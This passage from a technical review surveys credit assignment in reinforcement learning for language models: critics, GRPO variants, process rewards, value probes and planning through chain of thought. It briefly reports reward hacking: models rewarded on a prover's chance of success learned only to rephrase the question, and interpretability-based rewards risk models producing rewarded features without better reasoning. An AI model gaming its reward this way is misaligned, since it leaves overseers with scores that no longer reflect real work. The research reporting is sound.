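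SAO's advantage over GRPO seems to depend on the task. SAO relies on a critic that its developers trained in advance and did not release. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a reproduction without that critic. The reproduction did better than GRPO on tasks with many turns but worse on single-turn reasoning. It also lagged well behind GRPO early on, while its own critic was still poor. *Li²SAO* addresses this by starting with group comparisons and switching to the critic later.

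### How well critics rank actions

Kazemnejad and colleagues found in mathematics that a critic can predict returns well overall and still be unable to tell a good next step from a bad one. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on agents, run in October 2026. The researchers stopped an attempt partway, sampled several possible actions, and completed the task several times after each. They then checked how often an ordinary PPO critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the results.

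On ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop, accuracy fell with distance from the end of the task and was close to chance in the farthest third of cases. A critic that ranks early actions at random cannot provide useful conditioned reinforcement for them, and the final score also gives the least information about these actions.

Their method, SCALE, gives the critic a second output, p, which predicts the probability that the agent will complete the task. The change in p from one turn to the next is a TD error, and SCALE combines these changes as GAE does, but with a separate λ. It weights the result by how well p has been predicting success and adds it to the ordinary advantage. The weight is zero if p does no better than always guessing the average success rate. If half of all attempts succeed, that guess has a mean squared error of 0.25. In that case, an unbiased predictor with an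 error of 0.15 scores 0.4 on each of SCALE's two measures of quality, and SCALE multiplies the two scores to get a weight of 0.16.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, SCALE succeeded on 83.8% of WebShop tasks, 4.1 percentage points above the best competing method. It led by 2.9 points on ALFWorld and by 2.2 points on a set of simulated science tasks. In a separate test of tool use, average success fell from 51.75% to 46.25% when the researchers kept the extra prediction but stopped using it for credit, and to 39.75% when they used only the next change in p, as at λ = 0. The prediction of success therefore helped to reinforce earlier actions, but it worked much better when later evidence could correct it.

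It's less clear why SCALE needed a second prediction. If the only reward is 1 for success and there is no discounting, the value function is already the probability of success. In that case, the gain may come from the different training methods, since SCALE trains p as a yes-or-no forecast but fits the ordinary value by squared error.

### Extra attempts where the critic needs them

FOCUS checks a critic's estimates by having the agent make further attempts from selected points in a task. VinePPO makes further attempts from every step, which takes a lot of compute when each one may involve dozens of tool calls. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary, and FOCUS can restart the agent from any of these summaries. It chooses the ones where one more attempt should reduce the critic's error most.

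Suppose that one attempt from each of two states has failed, and the critic had valued one state at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. By Jiang and colleagues' formula, another attempt from the first state is worth about 15 times as much. FOCUS combines the critic's estimate V with the average result Ḡ of n continuations:

Ṽ = (V + nḠ)/(1 + n)

The advantage of the text between two summaries is the change in Ṽ, plus any reward. This is a one-step TD error with λ = 0, so until the final score arrives, all the credit comes from the value of the next state. In the storeroom example, with no discounting, the critic's estimates of 0.9 for the storeroom and 0.5 for the first room would give an advantage of 0.4 for entering the storeroom. After one failed continuation, the storeroom's value falls to 0.45, and if the first room's estimate stays the same, the advantage of entering becomes −0.05. FOCUS thus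 keeps conditioned reinforcement at full strength but corrects a misleading reinforcer before the actor learns from it.

With a 9-billion-parameter model and the same amount of generated text per training step, FOCUS scored 55.4% on a set of difficult searches, against 48.2% for GRPO and 46.6% for VinePPO. On legal reasoning, it scored 56.5%, against 52.4% for GRPO and 49.4% for VinePPO. Choosing the states for extra attempts at random cut the legal score to 52.7%, so the choice of states mattered as well as the number of attempts. With a 27-billion-parameter model, FOCUS led GRPO by only two points, which could have been due to chance.

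### Comparing attempts at the same state

Attempts at the same task often reach the same state, such as a page of search results. Feng and colleagues use these shared states in GiGPO ("group-in-group policy optimization"). GiGPO compares whole attempts, as GRPO does, but it also groups all the actions taken from the same state and compares the discounted returns that followed.

In the paper's WebShop example, one agent clicks the second item on a results page, goes back because it is wrong, then clicks the first item and succeeds. Another agent clicks "next page" and fails. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the purchase comes one step after the right click, the returns are 0.9 for the first item, 0.729 for the second and 0 for "next page". Subtracting their average of 0.543 gives 0.357, 0.186 and −0.543. The ranking is sensible, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent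 recovered from it.

GiGPO raised success by more than 12 percentage points on ALFWorld and 9 on WebShop compared with GRPO, with almost no extra computing time. But it does not restore conditioned reinforcement, because the group average is a baseline for actions taken at the results page and gives no credit to the search that led there. If an attempt reaches a promising page and then fails, the return for every step is zero.

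GiGPO also needs repeated states. In *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Liu (2026) argue that two steps can be compared fairly only if they share the same recent history as well as the same page. Under that rule, 33.7% of steps on WebShop and 44.5% on ALFWorld had no usable comparison. They therefore estimated each state's value from the average return of attempts that passed through it, and credited each step with the change in value. This method brings back conditioned reinforcement without a learned critic, and it raised WebShop success from 67.6% to 71.5%.

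*Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by joining all the attempts in a group into one map. It then solves for values such that each state's value equals the discounted average value of the states that followed it. Suppose that two attempts reach page P, then one continues to page Q and the other to page R, and both fail. Two other attempts reach Q by a different route and succeed. GiGPO gives the moves from P to Q and from P to R equal credit, because both returns are zero. On the joint map, ignoring discounting, Q is worth 2/3, R is worth 0 and P is worth 1/3. Moving from P to Q therefore gets credit of 1/3, even though that attempt failed.

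Here, page Q strengthens the action that led to it because of what happened on other occasions, as the click did for Skinner's rats. Critic-free training can therefore still include conditioned reinforcement, even though this method has no value network and discards its values after each update. With a small model, the method beat the strongest alternative on ALFWorld by 5.59 percentage points.

### Credit in hindsight

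Hindsight credit assignment starts from the outcome and works backwards. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, multiply the final return by a ratio, ρ, for each action. In theory, ρ is the probability of the action given that the attempt succeeded, divided by its probability beforehand. By Bayes' rule, this equals

ρ = P(success | state, action) / P(success | state)

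If an action raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4, ρ is 2. The ratio contains the same information as a change in value, although the method never estimates either probability.

Tan and colleagues approximate ρ by giving the model the attempt's outcome and measuring the probability it then assigns to each action. They divide this by the average for the attempt rather than by the action's original probability. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) object in *RELACE* that an action may be probable given the outcome only because it was probable all along, so they measure its probability both with and without the outcome.

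With a 7-billion-parameter model, Tan and colleagues' method reached a 91.4% success rate on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. With a smaller model, RELACE reached 96.35%, compared with 90.88% for GiGPO, though Chakrabarti and Indurthi took the results for competing methods from earlier papers.

Neither method restores conditioned reinforcement. When the final reward is zero, multiplying it by ρ still gives zero, so a promising state in a failed attempt cannot strengthen the steps that led to it. Both methods work backward from a reward to its likely causes, much as Jeong and colleagues propose that animals do.

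### Rewarding progress

Developers can also train a separate process reward model to score each step. Early versions learned from people's judgements of whether each step was correct, which are expensive to collect. Later versions learned to predict how often a model would succeed from that point. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report in *Rewarding Progress* that these automatic scores had improved results by only 1–2% over scores for the final answer. They argue that the reward for a step should be the change in the chance of success, not the chance itself.

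Suppose a strong model can solve a problem 90% of the time from the problem statement alone. If the reward for each step is the chance of success, each restatement of the question earns 0.9, and ten restatements earn 9. If the reward is instead the change in that chance, each restatement earns zero. When Setlur and colleagues trained models with rewards based on a strong model's chance of success, the models learned to do nothing but rephrase the question.

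The change in the chance of success equals the TD error of an accurate critic when there is no discounting and no reward before the end. But if this is the chance that the model being trained will succeed, adding the change as a reward moves the model in the same direction as the final score alone, because the policy gradient already uses the advantage. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure the change in the chance that another policy, the prover, will succeed when it takes over after each step.

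The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. One way to make a stronger prover is to let the original model try K times and keep the best answer. If its chance of success on one try is q, the prover's chance is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. A step that raises q from 0.1 to 0.2 then earns these rewards:

| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
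| Best of 4 | 0.344 | 0.590 | 0.247 |
| Best of 32 | 0.966 | 0.999 | 0.034 |

A prover that almost always succeeds gives almost no credit for a useful step. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, adding progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 6% over using final scores alone and required five to six times fewer samples. Of the two provers the researchers tried in these experiments, the smaller one, with 2 billion parameters, worked better even for training a 9-billion-parameter model.

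Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own change, so no later loss cancels a misleading gain. The shaping theorem does not cover this method, because it applies only if the agent adds up the changes over the whole attempt. A step that helps the prover but leaves the model unable to continue would still gain strength, like the choice of the storeroom at λ = 0, so their theory requires the prover to agree reasonably well with the model about which steps are good.

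Errors in the scoring model create a similar risk. If its estimate wrongly rises from 0.1 to 0.9 after a confident but false argument, the model being trained can learn to write such arguments. A critic that is still learning would lower its estimate as the final scores came in, but a fixed process reward model would keep rewarding them. Adding up the changes in the estimate prevents this only if the last change replaces the estimate with the actual score.

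### Sutskever's case for value functions

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, argued in November 2025 that value functions would return. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that a model trained on final scores learns nothing until it has proposed a solution, whereas a value function can "short-circuit the wait". If a model pursues an idea for a thousand steps and then finds it unpromising, the drop in value could immediately discourage the original decision to pursue it.

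λ determines whether the signal reaches that decision. At 0.95, almost none of the drop passes back a thousand tokens in one update, so the critic would first have to learn to recognize the bad idea at the point where the model chose it. With SAO's formula and a 2,000-token answer, about 72% of the drop would reach a decision a thousand tokens earlier.

Patel raised DeepSeek's objection that an unfinished line of reasoning is a poor guide to its result. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning", and that deep learning could make the prediction, though it might be difficult. The results from 2026 partly support him, since SAO, SCALE and FOCUS all did better than GRPO on agent tasks. But Liu and colleagues found that the rankings of ordinary PPO critics were near chance, which shows that DeepSeek had identified a real difficulty. The newer methods also need extra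 memory for a critic, and FOCUS uses part of its compute to check the critic's estimates.

Sutskever also conceded that anything possible with a value function is possible without one, "just more slowly". This is true in principle, because learning from final scores moves the policy in the correct direction on average. But if a task has 20 turns, the model chooses correctly half the time, and any mistake fails the task, only about one attempt in a million succeeds. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A critic helps with such a task only if it has learned to recognize progress on easier tasks.

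Setlur and colleagues' experiments suggest that this kind of transfer can happen. Their model, trained with progress rewards and guided in its search by the scoring model, solved many problems within 32 attempts that the original model had not solved in 256. Training on final scores alone might eventually have achieved the same, but a model that learns too slowly may never learn the task if its attempts are limited.

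## Value information inside models trained without a critic

GRPO learns no value function, but a model trained with it may still contain an estimate of how likely it is to succeed. Researchers have reported several signs of such an estimate since 2024. These findings can bear on three claims, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The model's activations contain information about value | Train a separate network to predict success from them |
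| The model uses this information to choose what to write | Raise or lower the signal and see whether the choices change to match |
| The value reinforces behaviour during training | See whether a rise in value changes the update for the tokens before it |

A signal is a conditioned reinforcer, in the sense that applies to a critic, only if it reinforces behavior during training. A signal can predict reward without doing this. For example, a rat might know that a click means food, and run to the dispenser whenever it hears one, without learning to press a lever that produces the click.

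Plain GRPO seems to prevent a model's internal value estimates from acting as conditioned reinforcers. A token's weight in the update depends only on the group's final scores, so a rise in an internal estimate halfway through an answer doesn't change that weight. According to one recent theory, value-like credit still reaches earlier steps through backpropagation, which computes how each of the network's parameters should change.

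### Training a probe to find value

A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, call each number a neuron. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the final score from one layer's list.

The probe learns from the model's own answers, which score 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training minimizes the probe's squared TD errors from one token to the next. Because the TD learning happens in the probe, it isn't evidence that the model itself learned through TD.

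Xu and colleagues mainly tested the probe just before the model began its answer. They measured how often it gave a higher value to a problem the model later solved than to one it failed, where guessing would give 0.5. The average across four models and two sets of problems was 0.67. Asking the models to state their confidence gave 0.52, and using the length of the question gave 0.62. For one of the four models, question length was a better predictor than the probe on both sets.

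Much of this early signal may therefore reflect how hard the problem looks, which is useful for a baseline but not for assigning credit to individual steps. The probe's accuracy was mostly above 0.8 when it was applied to the last token of a finished answer instead.

To find out which units carry the information, the researchers ranked the units by the total size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked. Accuracy hardly fell even when the probe kept only 1% of the units, which they call value neurons. A few units are therefore enough to predict success, but other units may carry the same information.

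### Setting the value units to zero

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Xu and colleagues therefore set the top 1% of value units to zero, one layer at a time, while a 7-billion-parameter model attempted problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers tested, and to 1.2% for one of them.

Setting random units to zero left accuracy at 74.6% on average. Zeroing units chosen by a similar probe for predicting the next token also made no difference (76.4%), while zeroing those that a standard pruning method rated most important reduced accuracy to 65.8%.

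The researchers then compared reasoning with factual recall, using value units from a single layer:

| Test | Kind of task | Normal accuracy | With value units at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the units may be specifically related to reward. The length of the answers could also explain the difference. If the damage gave each line of text a 1% chance of containing an error, a 70-line solution would be error-free only about half the time, while a one-line answer would be error-free 99% of the time.

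The paper describes these interventions as preliminary and names two confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different units, and the selected units might overlap with units with unusually large activations, which many computations could depend on. Intervening on exceptional units or weights chosen in four other ways reduced MATH500 accuracy by at most 9.4 percentage points, which makes the second confound less likely but does not rule it out. Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but do not report its results.

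Even without these confounds, the experiment would show only that the model needs the units, not that it chooses by value, because disabling a unit can impair performance whether or not that unit represents value. If the model chose by value, artificially lowering the signal should make it abandon a sound approach, and raising the signal should make it persist with a poor one.

### Pushing a signal in both directions

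Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) ran a similar test on a related signal in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They trained models to move through a maze of emoji in which one symbol brought a reward and another a penalty. The symbols had no obvious emotional meaning, and the effects remained when the researchers swapped them. Subtracting average activations gave one direction for rewarded moves and another for punished moves, and the two were nearly opposite after training.

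Adding the punishment direction to a model's activations on unrelated tasks made it express uncertainty, refuse requests, describe itself negatively and repeatedly abandon its line of reasoning. Adding the reward direction had the opposite effects. *How's it going*, a summary by the paper's first author, reports that the signal was also stronger in the reward direction when models answered mathematics and general-knowledge questions correctly than when they answered incorrectly, even at the same level of confidence.

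The researchers interpret the signal as an estimate of how well things are going for the system's goals, and do not claim that the model feels anything. One would expect a model that acts on a low value to repeatedly abandon lines of reasoning. But the direction also changes the tone and content of many other answers, so it may be closer to a general association with failure than to an estimate of future reward. Han said in the discussion below the summary that it was not yet known whether the signal follows the total reward of a route through the maze.

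Africa is repeating and extending the work in *Functional Wellbeing*, and identifies the original training method as Dr. GRPO, which has no critic. In the replication so far, the two directions became opposed in two Qwen models that learned the maze, but not in a Llama model that did not master it. In the larger Qwen model, the cosine between the directions fell from +0.15 after 100 training steps to −0.86 after 375 (−1 would mean exactly opposite).

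### Signals that predate reinforcement learning

These signals could come from reinforcement learning or from the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Xu and colleagues compared a base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with two models that other developers had made from it by reinforcement learning. They trained a value probe on each model.

When each probe kept 1% of the units, about 44% of the units selected in the base model were also selected in either trained model, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Most of the paper's intervention tests used the trained model from the SimpleRL-Zoo project. The paper does not name that project's training algorithm. The other trained model's name, PPO-Zero, suggests that it was trained with PPO, which uses a critic. The base model is the clearest case of a model without a critic because it had not undergone any reinforcement learning.

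The overlap shows only where the units are, without measuring how accurate their predictions are. It could arise simply because the probes tend to select units with large activations and further training leaves those units in place. The next-token probe selected almost entirely different units, which is evidence against this explanation. Comparing next-token probes across the three models would show how much overlap to expect from any probe.

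Han and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. The direction from a maze-trained model also changed the behaviour of models that had never seen the maze. The effects largely persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training. Signs of success and failure help predict text, since a confused argument is more likely to end in a correction or a wrong answer. A model could therefore learn these signs from written language without any reward.

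### Errors at single steps

Credit for a step depends on how value changes. To look for this change, Xu and colleagues divided answers into paragraphs and used repeated completions to measure the TD error across each paragraph, much as VinePPO does. They then trained a second probe to predict this error from the model's activations.

This signal was much weaker. Averaged over all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors was 0.28 for paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, and 0.15 when the threshold was 0.1. The researchers also rescaled each unit by its average and spread over the whole answer, including later paragraphs, so the probe's input contained some information from after the step being evaluated.

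As with value, a few units were enough to make the prediction. The researchers call these dopamine neurons, by analogy with the brain. In their examples, one such unit peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. Zeroing 20% of the units in earlier layers moved these peaks and dips when the units were chosen for their value information, but had little effect when they were chosen at random.

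At each paragraph boundary, the model wrote four continuations and a program kept the one that the second probe rated highest. Across three models, average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3% with this method, compared with 66.1% when the continuation was chosen at random and 67.3% when it was chosen by the model's own estimate of correctness. The activations therefore contained information about good steps that the models were not fully using on their own.

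### Reading a policy as a set of values

There is also a mathematical argument that every language model contains values. It comes from entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The temperature, τ, sets the size of the bonus. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total from taking action a in state s and following the best policy afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) defines the corresponding "soft" value of the state, which for a choice among separate actions is

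V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

As τ approaches zero, this approaches the value of the best action. The best policy chooses each action with probability exp(Q(s, a)/τ) divided by the sum of that quantity over all actions. Taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ

The log-probability of an action is thus its advantage divided by the temperature. Suppose τ is 0.5 and two possible tokens have Q-values of 1 and 0. The state's value is then 1.06, and the policy chooses the tokens with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the Q-values were 6 and 5, the state's value would be 6.06, but the probabilities would be the same. We can therefore calculate from the probabilities which token is better and by how much, but not whether the state's value is high or low. Conditioned reinforcement depends on the state's value, because it compares the value of one state with that of the next.

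A language model also computes a number, called a logit, for every possible token and converts the logits into probabilities with the same formula. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) conclude that any language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward function. They use this to explain how direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model without a critic on pairs of better and worse answers, can give credit to single tokens.

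The reward function in this identity is whatever would make the model's present behaviour optimal, and Rafailov and colleagues note that it need not be smooth or well-behaved. A rat that turns left or right with equal probability at every fork is also optimal for a reward function that makes both turns equally good. The identity therefore cannot show whether a tendency came from stored values or from repetition. The logits are also determined only up to a constant at each state, since adding 5 to all of them does not change the model's behaviour.

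The identity becomes more informative if training has reached the best possible policy for a known reward. The strength of the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, β, then has the role of τ. With no discounting, Rafailov and colleagues derive

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is a TD error. If β is 0.1 and training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.1 × log 2.5, or about 0.09. If the token brought no reward, the value must have risen by 0.09. Without knowing the reward, one cannot distinguish this rise in value from a reward of 0.09, because by the shaping theorem the same policy is optimal in both cases.

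Xu and colleagues' search experiment included a rough test of this formula. They scored each candidate step by how much more probable it was under the trained model than under the base model. Average accuracy was 63.5%, slightly worse than choosing at random. On an easier set of problems, the method reached 92.8%, compared with 90.7% for random choice. Real training stops well short of the optimum that the formula assumes, which may be why the differences in probability are a poor guide to value.

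Developers can also train the logits to behave as values. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) uses them as Q-values in the training objective, so the language model serves as its own value function. This method has no separate critic, but the values are an explicit part of its learning rule, not just an interpretation of the logits.

### Credit through backpropagation

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that GRPO's training updates carry value information. Their theory concerns the value gradient, which is how much the expected return would change if the numbers representing the current state changed slightly.

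The derivation starts with an imaginary model in which everything varies smoothly. Each state is a smooth function of the one before, and the reward is a smooth function of the states and actions. One can then trace the return backwards. Let λₜ be the effect of a small change in state t on the return. It satisfies

λₜ = Drₜ + γ(Dfₜ)ᵀλₜ₊₁

where Drₜ is the effect on the immediate reward and Dfₜ is the effect on the next state, including any effect through the action. If the final reward is twice the last state, and every state is half the one before it, λ is 2 at the last state, 1 at the state before and 0.5 at the one before that, with no discounting. Averaged over the chance events that follow, λₜ equals the slope of the value function. Backpropagation through such a model therefore passes back samples of the value gradient without a critic.

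GRPO makes the tokens of an answer more or less likely depending on the score, without differentiating the reward. Asadulaev and colleagues connect this kind of update to one that does differentiate the reward. They use an earlier result that the two are equal on average if the action is a smooth output plus random noise of a fixed kind and the reward varies smoothly with the action. Tokens do not meet these conditions, because the model cannot choose anything between "plus" and "minus".

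In a real language model, later positions read from earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, and backpropagation can follow those connections. It cannot follow the path through the choice of token, in which a slightly different state would have led the model to write a different word. Asadulaev and colleagues show that the missing part is at most

C√(H/log|V|)

where H is the entropy of the model's choice (a measure of its uncertainty), |V| here is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and C is a constant. They argue that the gap is usually small because language models are nearly certain of most tokens.

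With a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is about 0.07C for a choice with odds of 99 to 1, and about 0.25C for an even choice between two tokens. The approximation is therefore worst when more than one token is likely. Credit also matters most in those cases, since a token that the model was certain to write had no alternative.

A larger difficulty is that the signal GRPO backpropagates does not indicate whether a different state would have led to a better answer. GRPO's equivalent of λₜ is the gradient of the log-probabilities of the tokens from t onwards, each multiplied by its advantage. With an outcome reward, every token in the answer has the same advantage. The signal therefore indicates only how to make the text already written more likely, or less likely if the answer scored badly.

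The hypothesis therefore does not restore conditioned reinforcement. GRPO still carries the final score back to earlier tokens, as Hull's traces did. Its signal most closely resembles the one-sample "volatile" value that Fox and Loewenstein described.

The experiments do not test credit over time either. Asadulaev and colleagues trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, taken from 20 stages of its original training, to copy one of the letters A to D. The reward was the probability the model gave the correct letter. They scored each version by the strength of its value-gradient signal and its room for improvement. The rank correlation between this score and the actual gain from GRPO was about 0.60.

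This suggests that the score can help predict when reinforcement learning will work, at least on this task. But the answer is a single token, so no earlier step needs credit, and the reward is smooth by design. The researchers call the setting partly toy-like. They also cite work by de Oliveira suggesting that group comparisons are generally not enough to replace a critic in ordinary reinforcement-learning tasks.

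### TD-like signals within a prompt

A model can also learn from rewards described in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Llama 3 70B with a simplified two-step task. In each round, the model chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again. Only the second choice led to a reward. Each run had 30 rounds, and the choices in the first seven were random.

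The model did much better than chance. A Q-learning model fitted its choices better than a model based only on immediate reward, with a misfit of 2,729 against 2,864, so the first choice depended on what came later. A model that only repeated earlier choices fitted far worse.

Demircan and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe activations as combinations of a few simpler features. One feature correlated with the TD error (0.58) and jumped when a reward or a change of state was unexpected. Setting this feature to zero lowered the model's earnings and made its choices less like Q-learning. Removing the feature least related to the TD error did not make the model's choices less like Q-learning. In a larger task, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent in a grid, and removing four features like the first one made its predictions worse.

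This is stronger evidence that a model uses such a signal than a probe alone could give. However, the prompt contained every earlier choice and its result, and a model that planned from this record would also favour the better first choice. The researchers did not compare Llama's choices in the two-step task with a planner's. They also note that their autoencoders were specific to each task, that the match with Q-learning was imperfect, and that other models still need testing.

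The signal may not be specific to reward. When Llama read a random walk through a network of named points, with no rewards, some features correlated with the TD errors of a learner that predicts which points will come up later. The highest correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.18 for simple surprise at the next point. Costa and colleagues found something similar for dopamine in rats.

If Llama does learn by TD in the two-step task, the state reached by the first choice reinforces that choice within the prompt, as the click reinforced lever pressing. The effect would last only while the text is in the context. For an internal signal to reinforce behaviour permanently, the training update has to use it.

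Developers can deliberately turn information that researchers can read in a model's activations into a reinforcer. *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL*, a forum post, describes adding a reward at every token during GRPO, based on features in those activations. This carries a risk that a separate critic does not. Training can change the activations that determine the reward, so the model might learn to produce the rewarded features without reasoning any better.

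## Chain-of-thought reasoning as planning on top of a cached policy

A language model trained without a critic could still work out values when it needs them, by writing down what would follow from each option before choosing one. On this view, a model is planning when it writes a chain of thought before answering, and running a cached policy when it answers directly, relying on the tendencies it learned in training to continue certain questions in certain ways.

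Suppose someone asks a model whether to take the motorway or the back road to a shop that closes at six. If the model answers directly, it might say "the motorway", because that is the usual advice in its training text. If it uses a chain of thought, it might predict that roadworks on the motorway will delay arrival until ten past six, while the back road will get the person there at ten to six, and so recommend the back road.

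This is model-based control only if the text represents the relevant states and outcomes (here, the two arrival times), the model compares the options by those outcomes, and the comparison determines the choice. If an experimenter changed the motorway's arrival time in the text to half past five, the model should choose the motorway. If it still chose the back road, it must have decided in some other way.

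*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) proposes a similar arrangement for people and animals, with a flexible policy on top of a simpler default policy. In some simulations of the two-step task, the flexible policy chose like a planner and the default policy chose like a model-free learner. Disabling the flexible policy's network made choices less like a planner's. A language model uses the same weights to produce both the direct answer and the reasoning, so it has no such separate network.

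### Why an optimal policy never thinks

Thinking takes time and earns no reward by itself, so it isn't obvious why training on reward should produce it. Hanna and Corrado (2025) studied this question in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* using a "thought MDP". A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard description of a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. A thought MDP adds a thought state, τ, to the environment state, s. At each step the agent takes either an environment action, which can change s and earn a reward, or a thought action, which changes only τ and earns no reward. The policy depends on both s and τ, so a thought can change what the agent does next.

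For a reasoning model, the environment state is the question plus the part of the answer that determines the score. The thought state is the rest of the text.

Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. If a policy takes k thought actions before a good environment action, its value at the start is γᵏ times its value when it takes the environment action, where γ is the discount factor. Thought actions don't change the environment, so the policy could have taken the same environment action k steps earlier and received the same reward sooner. With γ = 0.9, three thought actions reduce a value of 1 to 0.729.

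The proof requires a discount factor below 1. With γ = 1, as is usual for language models, the delay from thinking doesn't reduce the return, so an optimal policy may or may not think. The proof also assumes that the agent can store the right action for every state. A language model can't memorize the answer to every possible sum, so it may still need to reason no matter how long it trains.

While a policy is imperfect, thinking can pay even with discounting. Let τ′ be the thought state that a thought leads to, and let q(s, τ, a) be the value of taking environment action a immediately. One round of policy improvement selects the thought if

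γv(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every environment action a

If the best immediate action is worth 0.3 and the agent's value after the thought is 0.8, then with a discount factor of 0.9, thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent learns to think. Once it has learned to act just as well without the thought, acting immediately is worth 0.8, so it stops thinking first.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent always walks left in one thought state and right in the other. After one round of improvement, it learns to switch to the better thought state and then walk to the goal. After four rounds, it walks right directly when near the goal but still switches first when far away, and after ten rounds it no longer thinks before walking.

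The thought helps only because the agent already had a good policy in the other thought state. If both thought states had made it walk left, switching would have gained nothing. Whether thinking emerges therefore depends on the policy the agent starts with. The same holds when it learns from samples. Let p₀ and p₁ be the minimum chances of reaching the goal without and with the thought, and let p_c be the minimum chance that the agent takes the thought. Thinking makes the goal easier to find, by the measure of difficulty Hanna and Corrado use, if

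p_c × p₁ > p₀

For instance, if a model solves 1% of problems directly and 40% after reasoning, reasoning in only one attempt in ten is enough, since 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

### Partial sums and routes between corners

To test whether language models meet this condition, Hanna and Corrado had eleven models add five four-digit numbers, with 1,000 sums per model. No model got more than 7.2% of the sums right without thinking, but accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1% with thinking. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 5.1% to 96.1%.

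However, the researchers put the correct partial sums into the prompt, so the models did not write the thoughts themselves and each had only a single addition left to do. The result shows that a good thought state makes success much more likely, but not how often the models would reach that state unaided.

In their other experiment, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid and could output the letters A and B, which had no effect on the grid. The researchers first trained it to imitate another agent that went to the lower right corner after an A and to the upper left corner after a B. Its new task was then to visit the lower right corner followed by the upper left, with a reward of 1 for success. They trained it on this task with REINFORCE, which has no critic.

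The agent learned much faster when it could output the letters than when the researchers blocked them. Without the earlier training, it learned nothing either way. Letters made up about 30% of its actions at first and later about 15%, or roughly two per attempt. A trained agent output A, went to the lower right, output B and went to the upper left.

So final rewards alone can teach an agent to think, without any learned value function. The letter A is a cue that triggers a habit the agent already has, and it doesn't predict the route or the reward. Hanna and Corrado point out that their model of thinking involves no forward prediction or search. Their theory explains why training would reinforce reasoning text, but the text could work by selecting among cached policies instead of simulating consequences.

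### Search with a language model as the world model

A program can make a language model plan by organizing its outputs into a search. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao et al., 2023) used one model both as an agent that proposes possible next steps, such as subquestions of a math problem, and as a world model that predicts the state each step would lead to. Later papers, such as *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025), kept these roles.

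The program combines the outputs by Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planning algorithm:

1. It starts from the question and follows the most promising steps found so far.
2. When it reaches a state it has not yet explored, the model proposes new steps and predicts the states that follow.
3. The model continues from one of these states, and the program estimates the reward for that continuation.
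4. The program passes the result back along the path and updates the value of each step.

After a set number of rounds, the program selects one line of reasoning. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, gives the usual rule for choosing which step to follow. The program picks the step with the highest

w/n + c√(ln N/n)

where w is the total reward after that step, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all the steps together, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose that c is 1 and that the search has tried one step eight times with an average reward of 0.75 and another twice with an average of 0.5. Their scores are 1.29 and 1.57, so the program tries the less familiar step next.

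The search assigns values to intermediate states. Unlike VinePPO's values, these determine the current choice and leave the weights unchanged, so they can guide behaviour without reinforcing it.

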